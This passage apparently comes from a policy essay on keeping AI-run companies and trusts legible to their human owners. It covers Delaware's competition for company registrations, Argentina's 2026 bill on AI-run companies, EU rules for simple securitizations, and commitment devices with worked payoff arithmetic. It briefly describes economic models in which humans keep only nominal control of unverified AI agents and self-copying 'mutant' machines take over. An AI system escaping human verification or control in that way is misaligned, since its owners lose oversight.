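Taxes and fees from companies supply more than a quarter of Delaware's general revenue, so driving them away would be expensive. Texas opened a specialist business court in 2024, and Tesla moved its registration there the same year after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2025 that it was leaving for Nevada. In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners and narrowed the range of company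 records shareholders can demand to see. Supporters said the change made the law more predictable and reduced wasteful lawsuits. But it shows that a state under competitive pressure may reduce what owners can learn about their own companies.

Some countries compete less. LoPucki compared eight jurisdictions and found that Germany, which requires a company to register where it has its actual headquarters, does not sell companies for use abroad, while Switzerland, the Cayman Islands and a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates sell them mainly for that purpose.

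### Argentina's bill

Argentina is competing openly for AI-run companies. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. Officials have presented the bill as part of a plan that also includes leaving AI unregulated and keeping company taxes low. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, shareholders could choose any governance law, but they would have to disclose who ultimately benefits from the company.

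Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would still require human involvement. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) cites legal analyses of the most autonomous type of company, which would keep its records on a blockchain.

| Person the draft requires | Role |
|---|---|
| Legal representative | Signs whatever needs a human signature |
| Promoter | Answers without limit for the company's obligations when it is formed |
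| Compliance officer | Needed wherever rules against money laundering apply |

A director who sets up or supervises an AI system would also remain answerable for what it does. But none of these roles, as described, requires anyone to understand the company's holdings.

Existing laws that require a human can leave that person with little control. In India, companies that own a limited liability partnership must name human partners, but LoPucki found that these partners' duties consist of filing documents and accepting penalties. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, but two corporate directors could outvote that person.

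President Milei replied to critics that a defined legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, because officials could deal with a named company instead of unregistered software. That is a fair argument for registering them, but a clear name, like the Algorithmic Corporation's registry, would help courts more than it would help confused owners. Congress had not passed the bill by early July, and The Next Web notes that no country has tested such a law at scale.

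### Why a legible owner might still win

Legibility could also earn money. A bank that can check a borrower's debts in a day may charge less than one that has to guess. An insurer may also charge less for holdings it can check. A business partner may prefer a trust whose promises it can verify. An owner who understands the holdings can also fix a mistake sooner.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives some theoretical support for keeping the requirement. In its model, companies find it profitable to use AI agents whose work nobody has verified, and humans are left with only nominal control. But the paper also predicts large profits for businesses that can prove what they did and accept liability for it, provided that shared ways to verify work exist and liability is priced realistically.

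Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should. If buyers can't reliably verify which machines are mutants, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model is extremely simple, but it suggests that legible owners can benefit only if other people can tell them apart from the rest.

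The savings would have to be large to close a three-point gap. If openness cut the interest rate on a $5 million loan by half a point, the trust would save $25,000 a year, one-twelfth of the rule's estimated $300,000 cost. Business partners may not insist on much openness either. LoPucki expected respectable people to sit on the boards of companies that algorithms control, because large companies pay directors $200,000 to $400,000 a year for a few meetings. Prominent people already served on Facebook's board, although Mark Zuckerberg had 55.9% of the votes and could dismiss them at any time.

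### The European reward for simple securities

The European Union has tried rewarding legibility in securitization, which turns a pool of loans into securities that investors can buy. Since 2019, EU law has given favorable treatment to deals that qualify as "simple, transparent and standardised" (STS). The conditions resemble the trust's rule. The pool must contain loans of a similar kind and no securities from earlier securitizations, which works like a limit on layers. The seller must supply at least five years of data on how similar loans performed, and an independent party must check a sample of the loans.

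In return, banks and insurers that buy the securities can hold less capital against possible losses. A bank's risk weight for the safest part of a deal can be no lower than 15% for an ordinary deal and 10% for an STS deal. At a capital requirement of 8%, a bank that buys €100 million would need at least €1.2 million of capital for the ordinary deal and €800,000 for the STS one. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, the STS deal saves it €40,000 a year, or 0.04% of the investment. Insurers can save far more. Under the standard formula, the capital charge on a top-rated senior security with a duration of five years is about 5% of its value if it qualifies as STS and 62.5% if it doesn't.

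Issuers have registered hundreds of STS deals, but the label did not restore the European market to its size before the 2008 crisis, and insurers still put very little of their money into securitizations. The EU's financial supervisory authorities advised in 2022 that changing the capital rules would not by itself revive the market. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed lower capital requirements for banks and lighter duties to investigate and report on deals. It also proposed relaxing the similarity condition for pools made up mostly of loans to smaller businesses.

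This evidence modestly supports the idea that legibility can bring financial benefits. The reward came from regulators, and even a very large discount attracted few insurers. The proposed reform also shows how a standard can loosen when its supporters want more people to use it. The trust should therefore treat cheaper credit as a possible bonus and not rely on it to cover the rule's costs.

### Ways to hold the line

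Owners who want to keep the rule can try to bring their competitors under it, or make it easier to keep alone.

| Method | What it needs | How it erodes |
|---|---|---|
| A law that binds all competitors | Power over companies registered elsewhere | Exemptions, and companies that move |
| Conditions set by lenders and exchanges | A few large institutions willing to turn business away | Rivals that accept the business |
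| Mutual commitments | Frequent checks and a penalty for cheating | Slow detection, and newcomers who never signed |
| Exceptions that expire | An end date and a limit on the total | Routine renewal |

A law would work best if it applied where a business operates. If a state limited only the companies registered there, owners could register in another state. But a rental building can't move, so the state could make any AI-run group that owns buildings there meet the same limits, wherever its companies are registered. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce on an online business. Exemptions are a danger even when nobody can leave, as India's layer limits showed.

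Lenders could require a current ledger and limit the number of entities as conditions of every loan. They already have a reason to care, and they can refuse to lend without waiting for a legislature. But they will insist only on what protects them. A bank with good security over one building may not mind if the trustees cannot understand the rest of the group.

Stock exchanges show how competition can weaken such requirements. For decades the New York Stock Exchange refused to list companies with non-voting shares. It began to relax this rule in the 1980s, when companies could list on less strict rival exchanges. In 2017 it listed Snapchat's owner, Snap, which sold non-voting shares to the public.

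A mutual commitment to keep the rule has to overcome each owner's temptation to cheat. Suppose two trusts bid for the same businesses. If both keep the rule, each earns $700,000 a year. If only one drops it, that trust earns $1 million and the other $600,000. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, and each earns only $650,000 because both lose more to confusion. Each trust earns more by dropping the rule whatever the other does, but both earn more if both keep it than if both drop it.

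Regular checks can change this. Suppose a trust that discovers a rival cheating drops the rule too, and each then earns $50,000 a year less than under the agreement. If an accountant checks once a year, a trust can gain $300,000 by cheating before anyone notices, and six years of lower earnings would cancel that gain. With quarterly checks, the gain is at most $75,000, which a year and a half of lower earnings would cancel. Requiring a deposit that a trust forfeits if it cheats would help too. The accountant can count companies and layers fairly easily, but has to read contracts to find businesses that a trust controls without owning. Rivals should also get legal advice before making an agreement, because competition law may forbid some agreements about how they do business.

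Expiring exceptions are the only one of these methods the family trust can adopt without anyone else's cooperation. They let the agent take an unusually good opportunity without permanently changing the rule, but trustees may renew them out of habit. If the trustees allow two extra companies a year and renew 90% of existing exceptions, the number of extra companies will settle at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 20, raising the effective limit from twelve to 32. If they renew only half, it will settle at four. The rule should cap the number of extra companies, perhaps at three, and each exception should end automatically unless two trustees pass a fresh test on the company it covers.
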